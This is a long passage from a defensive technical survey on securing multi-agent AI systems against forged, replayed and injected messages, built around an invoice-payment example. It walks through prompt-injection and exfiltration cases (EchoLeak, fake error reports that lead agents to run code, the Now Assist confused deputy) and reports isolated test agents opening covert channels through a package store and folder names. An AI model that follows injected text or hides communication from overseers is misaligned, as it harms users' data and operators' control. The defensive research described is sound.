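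The six errors were not independent, however, because all were legitimate database queries that used the word OR in a way that resembled an attack. An agent that often writes such queries would face false blocks in almost every task, while an agent that never uses a database might face none. Averages hide this difference, so operators should measure false blocks separately for each agent and tool. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting the affected tool from the pattern, which would still apply everywhere else.

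### What a permitted call does underneath

A whitelist checks the agent's call to a tool, but the tool may do something else. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that correctly checks whether a software patch is well formed, but also secretly deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call's name, arguments and result all look normal.

AgentBouncer checks system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. It holds each request until it decides whether to allow it. It decides most requests using a fixed list of 60 permitted patterns. For the rest, a language model judges whether the request is safe and needed for the task, and AgentBouncer reuses the answer for similar requests.

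Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering the attack, such as malicious tools and infected code. Of these 340 attacks on a coding agent, 99.41% succeeded without a defence and 10.59% succeeded with AgentBouncer. Most of the attacks that succeeded despite AgentBouncer used actions that were not clearly malicious, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The agent completed about as many harmless tasks with AgentBouncer (72.94%) as without it (71.47%), but each took 47 seconds longer on average.

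AgentBouncer denied at least one request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed. Many programs can carry on after a refusal, for example by showing a user's number when they can't look up the name. A false block does less harm when it stops one small step instead of the whole call.

Joos and Pradel also tested a pure whitelist, removing the language model and refusing every request outside the 60 patterns. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 72.94% to 8.24%, mainly because the agent could no longer write to files. The model had decided only about 8 of the roughly 28,000 requests in each task, but the agent could rarely finish when those were refused. Joos and Pradel add that a fixed policy may be enough for work with a known pattern. Paying invoices fits that description much better than programming does.

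If the payment tool runs on the invoice company's own computers, the company could use such a monitor to spot an unexpected connection to another server. If an outside provider runs the tool, the company sees only the request it sends and the reply, so it would have to check its bank statements against the payments it approved.

### Controls on the connection and on the action

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) tested several sets of controls on the same scripted cases in MCP-style systems. The cases were 18 violations, such as reusing a one-time approval or writing to a file without permission, and 25 legitimate workflows. The connection controls examined tool descriptions, identities and message headers, and sent risky actions to an operator for approval. The execution checks also compared each action with a list of who may do what to which resource.

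| Controls | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| None on actions | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Connection controls, operator approves every request | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Connection controls, operator declines every request | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| Execution checks | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

Liu built the execution checks twice, once as a central system and once as a gateway with separate services, and got the same result. The location of the checks therefore mattered less than their content. But Liu designed the violations around the properties that the checks enforce, so the zero result is little evidence of how the checks would handle other attacks.

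Results were less clear-cut in tests with live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. Without execution checks, DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out four of the attacker's goals. With the checks on, it attempted ten calls that would have served the attacker, and the checks blocked all ten. GPT-6.1-sol received the planted text in 141 of 144 sessions but never attempted the attacker's goal, so the checks had nothing to block.

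The checks still made some harmless tasks fail. In a follow-up with three other models and no attack, the agents completed 68 of 69 tasks without execution checks, 60 of 68 with one version of the checks, and 59 of 67 with the other. Liu had taken the permissions from the benchmark's reference solutions, so the checks refused a calendar entry if its title or time differed from the solution's. A company that writes its whitelist from a few examples of correct work would probably have the same problem.

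In all of these tests, Liu assumed that the system identified each caller correctly. An attacker who can forge the planner's approval does not have to break the payment rule, because the forged approval puts a matching entry in the monitor's record.

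## Confirming who sent a message and that nobody changed it

A forged approval gets past the payment rule if the monitor takes the sender's name from the message, because anyone who can put a message on the link can write "planner". Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests include a self-reported name like this. In the example from the protocol's July release post, the calling program gives its name as "my-app" and its version as "1.0", and any other program could send the same values.

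The company needs proof of who is at the other end of a connection, proof that a message is exactly what its sender wrote, and proof that it is not a repeat. Each proof requires a different technique.

### Checking both ends of a connection

An agent proves its identity with a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. Its software keeps the private key secret and gives out the matching public key. The software uses the private key to compute an answer that nobody else can produce but anyone can check with the public key. A certificate, signed by an authority the company trusts, links the public key to a name such as "planner".

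When the planner opens a connection to the payer, mutual authentication works roughly like this:

1. The payer sends its certificate.
2. The planner's software checks that the trusted authority issued the certificate and that the name on it is "payer".
3. The payer signs a record of the exchange so far, which includes random values that both sides have just chosen. Someone who had merely copied the certificate could not do this.
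4. The planner sends its own certificate and signs the record too, and the payer checks both.
5. Both sides use secret keys agreed during the exchange to encrypt what follows and to detect changes on the way.

An ordinary web connection leaves out step 4, so the website proves its identity but the visitor does not. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the visitor then often relies on a bearer token, a string that gives access to anyone who presents it, including an attacker who has stolen it. They recommend mutual authentication between agents, so that the receiver knows who is calling before it processes any message.

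Each agent needs its own key. If all three agents in the invoice company shared one, the payer could confirm that a message came from the company's system but not that the planner sent it, so a compromised reader could pose as the planner. The software around the model should hold the keys, so that a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal them.

### Signing a message

A digital signature protects the message itself. It starts with a digest, a short value computed from the whole message. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 32-byte digest for a message of any length. Changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different digest, and finding a second message with the same digest should be infeasible.

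1. The reader's software writes the fields in a fixed order and computes the digest.
2. It uses its private key to compute a signature for that digest and attaches the signature to the message.
3. The monitor computes the digest of the message that arrived.
4. The monitor uses the reader's public key to check whether the signature fits this digest.

If m is the message the reader sent, H(m) its digest and k the reader's private key, the signature is

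σ = Sign(k, H(m)).

The monitor receives a message m′, which may or may not be the same as m. With K as the reader's public key, it accepts m′ only if

Verify(K, H(m′), σ) = true.

The table shows what happens to the reader's message about invoice 1042.

| What the attacker does | What the monitor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes account A to account B | The signature does not fit the new digest |
| Changes 4,800 euros to 8,400 | The signature does not fit the new digest |
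| Changes the account and signs with a different key | The signature does not fit the reader's public key |
| Changes the account and removes the signature | The message has no signature, so the monitor refuses it |
| Resends a genuine message from last month | The signature is valid |

The changed amount is the most useful case because it passed both the message whitelist and the payment rule. A signature covers every field, including those the company has no trusted record to check against.

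The monitor must already have the reader's public key, or get it from a source it trusts. If it used a key that arrived with the message, the attacker could include their own key.

### Detecting repeats

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) lists replay attacks, in which someone captures a valid message and delays or resends it, among the threats to agents. The signature is no help here because the message really is genuine. The sender has to include something that makes each message different:

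- With a counter, the planner numbers its messages to the payer, and the payer refuses any number it has already passed. A jump from 41 to 43 also reveals that message 42 is missing.
- With a timestamp, the payer refuses messages older than a set limit. Both machines need accurate clocks, and a repeat within the limit still gets through.
- With a nonce, a random value used only once, the payer refuses any value it has seen before. It has to remember the old values, but a timestamp lets it forget those that are past the time limit.

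The earlier rule of one approval per invoice already stops some repeats. A counter also works for messages that may legitimately have the same content twice, such as a daily report that no invoices are waiting.

These values must be inside the signed part of the message. Velida, in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, gives sample code for a hypothetical health application with a five-minute limit and a shared store of used nonces. In that code, the signature covers digests of the content and the conversation, but not the timestamp or nonce that the replay check reads. An attacker could therefore attach new values to an old message without breaking the signature. A safer signature covers everything the receiver relies on:

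σ = Sign(k, H(sender, receiver, counter, time, content))

Including the receiver stops an attacker from redirecting a genuine message to a different agent.

Replay checks can also reject legitimate messages. If a person takes a day to review an unusual invoice, the message will be far past a five-minute limit when they release it. The monitor should check the message's timestamp on arrival, then sign its own record of the later release. Velida also warns that if the store of nonces goes down, the replay check has nothing to compare messages with.

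### Why encrypting each connection is not enough

Suppose the planner's approval goes through a broker that has an authenticated, encrypted connection to each side. Like a model router, the broker decrypts each message and encrypts it again before passing it on. An attacker who controls the broker can change the account while the message is decrypted, without causing an error on either connection. The payer still correctly confirms that it is talking to the broker and that nobody has changed the message since the broker sent it.

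If the planner signs its approval, the payer can detect the change. The broker can still read the approval or refuse to forward it, but it can't produce a valid planner signature for an altered version without the planner's private key. The payer's software has to verify the signature itself, because an attacker who controls the broker could falsely report that the check succeeded.

Budzyn and colleagues likewise warn that an intermediary could alter a message between two protected connections, and they recommend wrapping the message in a signed envelope. They also describe a problem with JSON, the text format that MCP uses. An honest intermediary that reads a JSON message and writes it out again may change its spacing or field order. This changes the digest even though the data is the same, so the payer rejects a genuine approval. To prevent this, the intermediary can forward the original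 bytes, or both ends can compute the digest from a canonical form, in which fixed rules determine the spacing and order.

The signature protects a message only between the software that signs it and the software that verifies it. A malicious model router can therefore change an approval before the planner's software signs it, unless the model provider signs the model's answers, as Luo and colleagues propose.

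Budzyn and colleagues, of the telecommunications company Orange, published their design in October 2026. It is mostly theoretical, and they list the overhead of signing each message among what still needs measuring. They report that a signature takes up 64 bytes with ECDSA, a common method, and 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, or 38 to 72 times as much, with ML-DSA, a newer method meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-DSA signatures are faster to check, so the extra overhead comes mainly from sending them. That could matter for drones on weak links but would hardly matter for the invoice company, whose agents wait for a language model at every step.

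### When an intermediary has to rewrite the message

Some intermediaries have good reason to change what they forward. The invoice company might add an agent that translates foreign invoices, or one that condenses twenty invoices into a daily list for the planner. The reader's signature won't match the new text, even if the translation or summary is accurate. The list will have a valid signature only from the agent that wrote it. According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI07 Explained*, agent frameworks routinely summarise messages, which destroys the evidence of where their contents came from.

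Important fields such as amounts and account numbers do not need translation, so the reader can sign them as a separate block that the translator must forward unchanged. The summarising agent can attach the signed originals to the daily list, so that ordinary code can compare each amount in the list with the original. Somebody still has to judge whether a summary of free text is accurate.

Budzyn and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that a message meets certain conditions without revealing its contents. The receiver can check a proof in milliseconds, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Messages also grow as each agent along the chain adds its own proof. They acknowledge that a false or malicious result still gets a valid proof if it satisfies the conditions. For example, a translator's message would pass with the wrong delivery date if the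 conditions permitted that date.

### What MCP and A2A require

Neither protocol provides all of these protections by default.

| Protocol | Required | Optional or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 version | If a server uses the protocol's authorisation scheme: a token with every web request, and a check that the token is meant for that server | Authorisation itself |
| A2A 1.0 | HTTPS (encrypted web traffic) in production, and authentication of every incoming request | Mutual authentication, checking the server's certificate, signing agent cards |

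The token rules come from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass a caller's token on to another service. These rules limit where a token works but don't tie it to the contents of a request, so the payer would send the same token with a payment to account A as with one to account B. The security document warns that someone who steals a token can make requests that "appear legitimate".

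AI Era's *A2A Protocol* reports that version 1.0 of A2A accepts several ways to authenticate a caller, including API keys, tokens and mutual authentication. The specification says only that clients "should" check the server's certificate, and a client that skips this check could open an encrypted connection to an attacker without noticing. AI Era also finds no protection against replayed messages, no fixed signing algorithm and no way to extend trust across several hops.

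A2A also sends the caller's credentials with the web request rather than identifying the caller in the message body, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains. If a broker receives the planner's message and forwards it to the payer in a new request, the payer sees the broker's credentials. A developer who wants the payer to verify the planner's own signature has to add one.

A company can issue keys to all its own agents, but it has to agree with other companies on whose certificates to accept. Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, write that deployments still lack a common baseline for verifying agents across organisations and withdrawing their credentials. Their document is an early draft of a possible standard.

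Security guidance is stricter than the protocols. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, and the seventh, ASI07, is insecure communication between agents. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) connect ASI07 with forged messages that "misdirected entire clusters". They name a specific case for six of the ten risks, but not for this one.

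In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes how such an attack could happen under A2A. An attacker registers a fake agent that copies a real agent's description, other agents accept it, and the attacker intercepts or changes their instructions. Sotiropoulos recommends mutual authentication and message signing. The OWASP guidelines that Velida quotes also call for nonces, timestamps and signed agent cards.

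### Signed agent cards

The documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, warns that anyone who alters an agent's card can send the host's calls to another machine, remove a login requirement or list abilities the agent lacks. Encryption protects the card only in transit, whereas a signature lets a recipient check it for changes even after a registry has stored it or another agent has passed it on.

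To sign a card under A2A 1.0, the provider puts it in canonical form and signs the result. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, the signature identifies the key that the host needs and can include a web address for it. But an attacker can sign a false card with their own key and include that key's address, so the host needs its own list of trusted signers. A2A leaves that list to the operator, who must also decide what happens when a provider withdraws a key.

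Guirao Aguilera and colleagues considered a break-in at a provider's domain the most severe attack. If the host downloads the public keys from that domain, the attacker can replace both the card and the keys. A host that already has the right key will reject the replacement card, unless the attacker also stole the private key.

A2A makes signing cards optional, so a host may accept unsigned cards and verify signatures only when they are present. An attacker can then alter a signed card and delete its signature. In AG2, developers have to turn on both signing and verification. A company that knows a provider signs its cards should refuse any unsigned card from that provider.

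### Fixing descriptions by digest

A signature does not stop a provider from changing its own card or tool description. Budzyn and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which an attacker offers a harmless agent, waits for users to approve it, and later changes what it does. The new version may have a valid signature.

The company can record a digest of what it approved. When someone reviews the payment tool, the monitor stores the digest of its full definition, including the name, description and arguments. Before each use, it allows the tool only if

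H(current definition) = H(approved definition).

If the digests differ, the monitor withholds the tool until someone approves the new version. The same check works for agent cards. The check should cover every field the model reads, since an attacker could put an instruction in any of them.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), an MCP server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, so the company does not need a separate set of digests for each connection.

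Digests work best for descriptions that rarely change. If a provider corrects spelling mistakes every week, the reviewer may start approving changes without reading them. Showing only the changed words would speed up the review, but the company may do better to choose a provider that releases fewer versions.

A matching digest proves that the description is the one somebody approved, but not that it is true. MCP tools can include hints about how they behave, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to treat these as untrusted by default. The code behind a tool can also change while its description stays the same. Velida's design addresses this by adding a digest of the agent's software to its card, signed by the system that built the software. A company can do this for agents it runs itself, but with an outside provider it has to trust that the software on the provider's machine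 is the version named on the card.

### What a valid signature proves

If every agent signs its messages and every receiver checks the signatures and counters, an attacker who controls only the channel cannot change, forge or repeat a message unnoticed. This would block the attacker that He and colleagues tested. An attacker who controls the channel can still withhold or delay messages.

A valid signature on the planner's approval proves that someone with the planner's private key signed that exact content. It does not prove that the planner is honest, that nobody has taken it over, or that its information is correct.

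| Source of the false message | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| An attacker on the link between planner and payer | Yes |
| A broker that alters the planner's approval | Yes, if the payer verifies the planner's own signature |
| A router that alters the answer of the planner's model | No, because the planner's software signs the altered answer |
| An attacker who has taken over the planner | No, because the attacker can use the planner's key |
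| An honest reader that a fraudulent invoice has deceived | No, because the reader signs what it believes |
| An agent that won the task by exaggerating its abilities | No, because it signs with its own key |

Stronger authentication would not have changed the outcome in the last case. LevelBlue's rogue agent could have had a valid certificate and a signed card, and signed every reply. The host would have verified all of it and still sent the currency question to the wrong agent.

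The signatures do leave evidence of which agent supplied the false answer, so the operator can cut that agent off, though perhaps not immediately. In the system that Budzyn and colleagues describe, agents have short-lived certificates, and the operator stops renewing the rogue agent's. The agent can keep opening new connections until its current certificate expires, unless each receiver also checks a list of withdrawn identities.

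## Attacks that break no whitelist rule

The invoice company can now check every message's route, fields and signature, and every call to the payment tool. The table shows the result of each check for seven attacks. The field check includes the comparisons with the supplier register and with earlier messages. The tool check applies the full payment rule, and the signature check includes a counter.

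| Attack | Route check | Field check | Tool check | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges the planner's approval, with the right amount and account | Allows it: the planner may write to the payer | Allows it: the values match the invoice details | Allows it: the forged approval is on record | Blocks it: the outsider lacks the planner's key |
| An outsider resends an old, genuine approval | Allows it | Blocks it: that invoice already has an approval | Blocks it: that invoice is already paid | Blocks it: the counter is out of date |
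| The account changes to one that is not in the register | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it only if the change happened between agents |
| The account and supplier number change to those of another listed supplier | Allows it | Allows it: the register has this pair | Allows it: the planner approved this account | Blocks it only if the change happened between agents |
| The amount changes from 4,800 to 8,400 euros | Allows it | Allows it: the amount is under the limit | Allows it: the planner approved this amount | Blocks it only if the change happened between agents |
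| A supplier splits a 24,000 euro bill into three invoices of 8,000 | Allows it | Allows it: each invoice is new and under the limit | Allows it: each has its own approval | Allows it: the reader signs all three |
| A false fraud warning persuades the planner not to pay | Allows it | Blocks a warning added to a message, but not one in the invoice itself | Has no call to check | Blocks it only if someone added the warning between agents |

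An attacker who switches to another listed supplier's account has to change the supplier number too, because otherwise the register shows a mismatch.

If the false details come from a fraudulent invoice or a compromised agent, the signature is valid, and the last four attacks in the table can get past every check.

A whitelist can't correct a planner that sends no approval, but the company could set an alarm for invoices that have waited three days. Someone would then have to investigate each one, including those the planner was right to refuse.

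### False content in a permitted form

Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested forged approvals in a system that managed 1,000 email records (*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, 2026). One agent gathered information, a validator approved or rejected the task, and an executor carried it out. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

When a program that forged approvals replaced the validator, the executor carried out every unsafe task. Requiring a signature made no difference when the attacker held the signing key. A separate whitelist, which specified the permitted actions and the records they could affect, blocked every unsafe task even without signatures.

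The whitelist did so well because it matched the researchers' labels on all 60 tasks. It checked only the proposed action and the records involved, so it could not have detected a permitted action based on a false fact, such as paying a listed supplier 8,400 euros instead of 4,800.

Comparing each invoice with its purchase order would catch the wrong amount, but it would also block legitimate invoices that include an unexpected delivery charge.

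Safin and colleagues also planted a false claim of prior approval in a document that the first agent retrieved. The validator did not approve any unsafe tasks as a result, but it treated the claim as suspicious and rejected 49.1% of the safe ones. An attacker who fails to get a harmful action approved may therefore still block about half of the legitimate work. The validator rejected 59.3% of safe tasks when the signature and whitelist checks were removed, but the difference is probably due to chance because those checks run only after the validator has decided.

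When a model removed such claims before the validator read them, wrongful rejections fell to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the whitelist still blocked them.

### A trusted agent passes on hostile text

An attacker can also get a genuine agent to send the harmful message. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) put fake error reports into web pages and files. The agent that opened the page or file passed the report to the orchestrator, which assigns the work, as if the error were real. The orchestrator then told a third agent to fix the error by running the attacker's code.

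A whitelist of routes and tools would have allowed every step of the attack. Each message came from the agent named as its sender, and running code was part of the third agent's job.

Triedman and colleagues tested the frameworks AutoGen, MetaGPT and Crew AI with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each model. The systems ran code from hostile web pages in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Older prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

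The averages are uncertain because some do not match the results for individual models. For example, when AutoGen's agents acted in a fixed order, the four models' success rates averaged about 77%, but the paper reports an average of 58%.

The attack works because agents use each other's status reports to decide what to do next. An agent may distrust instructions on a web page but accept the same text when another agent reports it as an error.

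One cautious agent did not always stop the attack. In one run, the agent responsible for writing code refused to produce anything malicious. The agent that read files then wrote a malicious program, with a comment saying not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

These models are from 2024. Newer ones may be harder to fool with explicit instructions, but Wang and Mannby found that strong 2026 models still accepted false facts in another agent's report.

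A designer could replace free-text status reports with a few fixed codes. If the reader in the invoice company can report only "done", "unreadable" or "wrong format", it can't pass on an attacker's instructions. But agents also use error reports to recover from real problems, and a planner that receives only "unreadable" won't learn that the file needs a password.

The security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in Google's framework for building agents. The company's *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* recommends that agents with more privileges not trust unvalidated output from agents with fewer. It also recommends that software that does not depend on a language model check the chain of commands before anything runs.

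A simple version would forbid running code in any job that has opened an outside web page. That would stop this attack, but it would also prevent a coding assistant from looking up a library's documentation and then testing its program.

### A permitted destination carries data out

Whitelists of destinations can fail when a permitted service forwards data elsewhere. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit it by emailing an employee hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's software would then load the image automatically and send the information out with the request.

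Microsoft allowed images only from whitelisted domains, which excluded the attacker's server. But one of the whitelisted Microsoft services could fetch content from other addresses, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

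EchoLeak involved a single assistant, but a multi-agent system with a similar list could have the same weakness. Another attack did not need a forwarding service. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent product that by default could contact only listed domains, including Anthropic's own service. Researchers at Prompt Armor showed that an attacker could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The invoice company would make a similar mistake if it listed its bank as a permitted destination without restricting which accounts it could pay.

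Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, prove that this weakness affects a whole class of monitors. Suppose a monitor's decision D depends on the sender h, its purpose p, the operation o, the data's label L, the destination s and the chain of permissions c, but not on the message's content or size. Let m be a harmless message and m′ one that contains a secret. If all the other details are the same, then

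D(m) = D(m′) = D(h, p, o, L, s, c).

A monitor that allows m must therefore also allow m′. If outsiders can read what arrives at s, the secret leaks. The proof does not apply to a monitor that examines the content or limits the amount of data.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also tried 26 attacks on simulated office tasks. Without a defence, 18 leaked data. With a whitelist of destinations, three did, all through comments on a public code review, the only permitted destination that outsiders could read. A monitor that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate messages, because they contained confidential material that their recipients were supposed to receive.

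Listing exact addresses instead of whole sites can make a whitelist safer. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a whitelist of trusted sites is not enough, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's agents may therefore load an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler is unlikely to have found an address containing a user's private data. If it hasn't found an address, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

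This protects against leaks through the address, but doesn't make the page trustworthy. It also triggers warnings about harmless pages that the crawler hasn't seen, and people may learn to click through these warnings. A fixed list of domains has an even bigger drawback for agents that search widely for information. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) calls such lists impractical because these agents' usefulness depends on consulting many different sources.

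A company could also limit how much data an agent sends each day. This would slow the theft of a customer database, but it wouldn't stop the theft of a password, which fits in one short message. The limit would also block legitimate transfers of large files.

### Borrowed privileges

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this with a set R that records who may access which resource. The problem occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

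(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee who can't open the personnel database might ask an agent that can to list everyone's salary.

The problem can also arise between agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported a case in Now Assist, an AI platform from the business software company ServiceNow. AppOmni, the security company that found it, set up an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. Its researcher used the account to submit a ticket containing hidden instructions. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent couldn't carry out the instructions itself, so it passed them to another agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the researcher's ticket, where the researcher could read it.

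ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Both agents had the administrator's permissions, so the system allowed every step. They could also contact each other because Now Assist, by default, groups agents deployed in the same channel into one team. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended these behaviours, and it clarified its documentation.

AppOmni, which sells a product that detects such attacks, demonstrated that a whitelist of routes provides little protection if the default settings fill it with routes nobody needs, but not how often the attacks would succeed.

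AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs on separate teams, which prevents them from asking each other for help with unusual requests. It also recommends having a person approve any tool that changes records or sends emails. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that one operation involving five agents can produce five approval requests, and that a request to "update customer record" might hide a direct change to a live database. The paper catalogues threats and does not measure how often reviewers approve such requests by mistake.

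Software can instead reduce an agent's permissions each time it delegates work. In DelegateGuard, Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor, a grant lists the data labels L, operations O and destinations S that an agent may use, and the number of further delegations d. When a parent agent delegates to a child, the monitor requires that

L(child) ⊆ L(parent), O(child) ⊆ O(parent), S(child) ⊆ S(parent) and d(child) < d(parent).

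The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's. If the user cancels the task, the monitor withdraws every permission that came from it.

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a fixed whitelist in ten cases. In five, an agent continued after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, an agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The whitelist allowed all ten, and DelegateGuard blocked all ten. In a longer test with agents running the small model Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to 9, and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. The remaining leaks all went through the public code review, where the proof shows that such a monitor cannot stop them.

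*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls for every agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a person. In the Now Assist attack, it could be traced to the administrator who started the task. Shrinking permissions would have stopped the attack only if that first grant had covered just the ticket the administrator wanted to categorise, rather than everything the administrator could access.

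Such grants are difficult to write. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the first grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. When they left out permission to send data, the monitor blocked all 45 harmless tasks.

The method also conflicts with separation of duties. In the invoice company, the planner approves payments but cannot make them. Under DelegateGuard's rule, the planner could delegate payment authority to the payer only if it had that authority itself, which would let a compromised planner pay an attacker directly. To avoid this, the company would have to give the payer its own grant and keep the payment rule as a separate check.

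Another option is to check the path a request took to reach a tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, a monitor that does this. In one example, an untrusted agent tried to get another agent to unlock a door. SEAgent blocked the call and warned the user.

### Harmless steps that add up

Permitted steps can combine to cause harm that isn't apparent from any one of them. In a demonstration by Trail of Bits, one agent read a hostile web page and later opened private medical records. It then sent code containing the records to a second agent, which ran the code and sent the records to the attacker. Reading web pages, opening records and running code were all permitted.

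Willison calls this combination of untrusted content, private data and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* finds the same combination in EchoLeak. Copilot processed an outsider's email, could retrieve confidential files and had a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak.

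Trail of Bits suggests removing a system's ability to send data out whenever it can access untrusted material. A less strict rule would block outside communication only after a job has also used private data. Either way, the monitor has to track the whole job, because one agent may read the data and another send it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that approval screens often show each agent's tools separately, so a human reviewer may never see the full sequence.

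The invoice company needs all three abilities. Its reader opens documents from outsiders, its planner uses supplier records, and its payer contacts the bank. Either rule would stop every payment. The company can instead limit what a payment call contains. An invoice number, an account and an amount leave almost no room for stolen data if all three must match an approval. A free-text payment reference could carry stolen data, so software should fill in the reference from the invoice number. Suppliers could then no longer have their own reference on each payment.

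The three invoices of 8,000 euros also add up to harm, because together they exceed the 10,000 euro limit. The company could limit the total for each supplier over 30 days. If T is the total already paid or in progress and x is the new payment, the rule might be

T + x ≤ 20,000.

It would allow the first two invoices and block the third, which would bring the total to 24,000 euros. The supplier could still collect 16,000 euros without exceeding either limit. An attacker with several listed suppliers could collect more, unless the company also limited total payments to all suppliers.

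A total limit would also block honest suppliers in busy months. An attacker could use up a supplier's allowance by submitting false invoices in its name, and the supplier's genuine invoices would then fail. The limit would therefore reduce theft but make it easier to stop payments.

### Traffic outside the monitor

A monitor cannot block traffic that does not pass through it. *Silent Egress* (2026) examines agents' network traffic instead of their written answers and shows that sensitive data can leave through tool calls. A monitor that checks only the answers would miss this.

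A company's own network logs may not show this kind of attack either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail account. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data could leave without passing through the user's browser or the company's computers. A company that uses such an agent has to rely on the provider's monitoring or keep private data away from the agent.

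Agents can also find a hidden route without an outside attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents the company had tried to isolate during security tests in July 2026 communicated through an internal store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files.

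According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the store in May to exchange notes, with login details OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new tasks and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages in folder names instead.

OpenAI couldn't remove the store because some tasks needed its packages. Giving each agent a separate, read-only copy would prevent agents from leaving notes for each other in it, but would take more storage and maintenance. The invoice company's supplier register is a similar shared resource. If agents can edit a supplier's name or add a comment, they can pass text to each other without sending a message. Read-only access would prevent this, but a person would have to make every change.

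## Judging message content and tracking where data came from

A whitelist that limits invoice amounts will accept a false amount if it is under the limit. A company can add a judge, a language model that reads each message or tool call and decides whether it is acceptable. It can also add origin tracking, software that labels data with its source and prevents untrusted data from setting a sensitive argument, such as the account in a payment. A judge can handle free text but may be wrong. Origin tracking applies fixed rules, but agents finish fewer tasks under it and people have to approve more of the agents' actions.

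### Sentinel Agents

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a monitor for conversations that several agents share. Sentinels look for threats, and a coordinator decides how to respond, for example by quarantining an agent. A sentinel can combine three methods:

- Fixed rules search for phrases typical of attacks.
- Behaviour checks look for patterns such as more than eight messages from one agent within ten seconds.
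- A language model scores each message for five kinds of attack, including prompt injection, data theft and false statements.

A sentinel can check messages before they are delivered, or it can check copies without being able to block the originals. Gosmar and Dahl tested the second kind, which could not have stopped a false payment approval. Their results therefore measure only how well the sentinel recognised attacks.

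They used 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by the model Grok 4.7, and ran two small models as judges.

| Detector | Attacks flagged, of 500 | Harmless messages flagged, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase rules | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 12B, phrase rules and behaviour checks | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B, phrase rules and behaviour checks | 276 | 58 |

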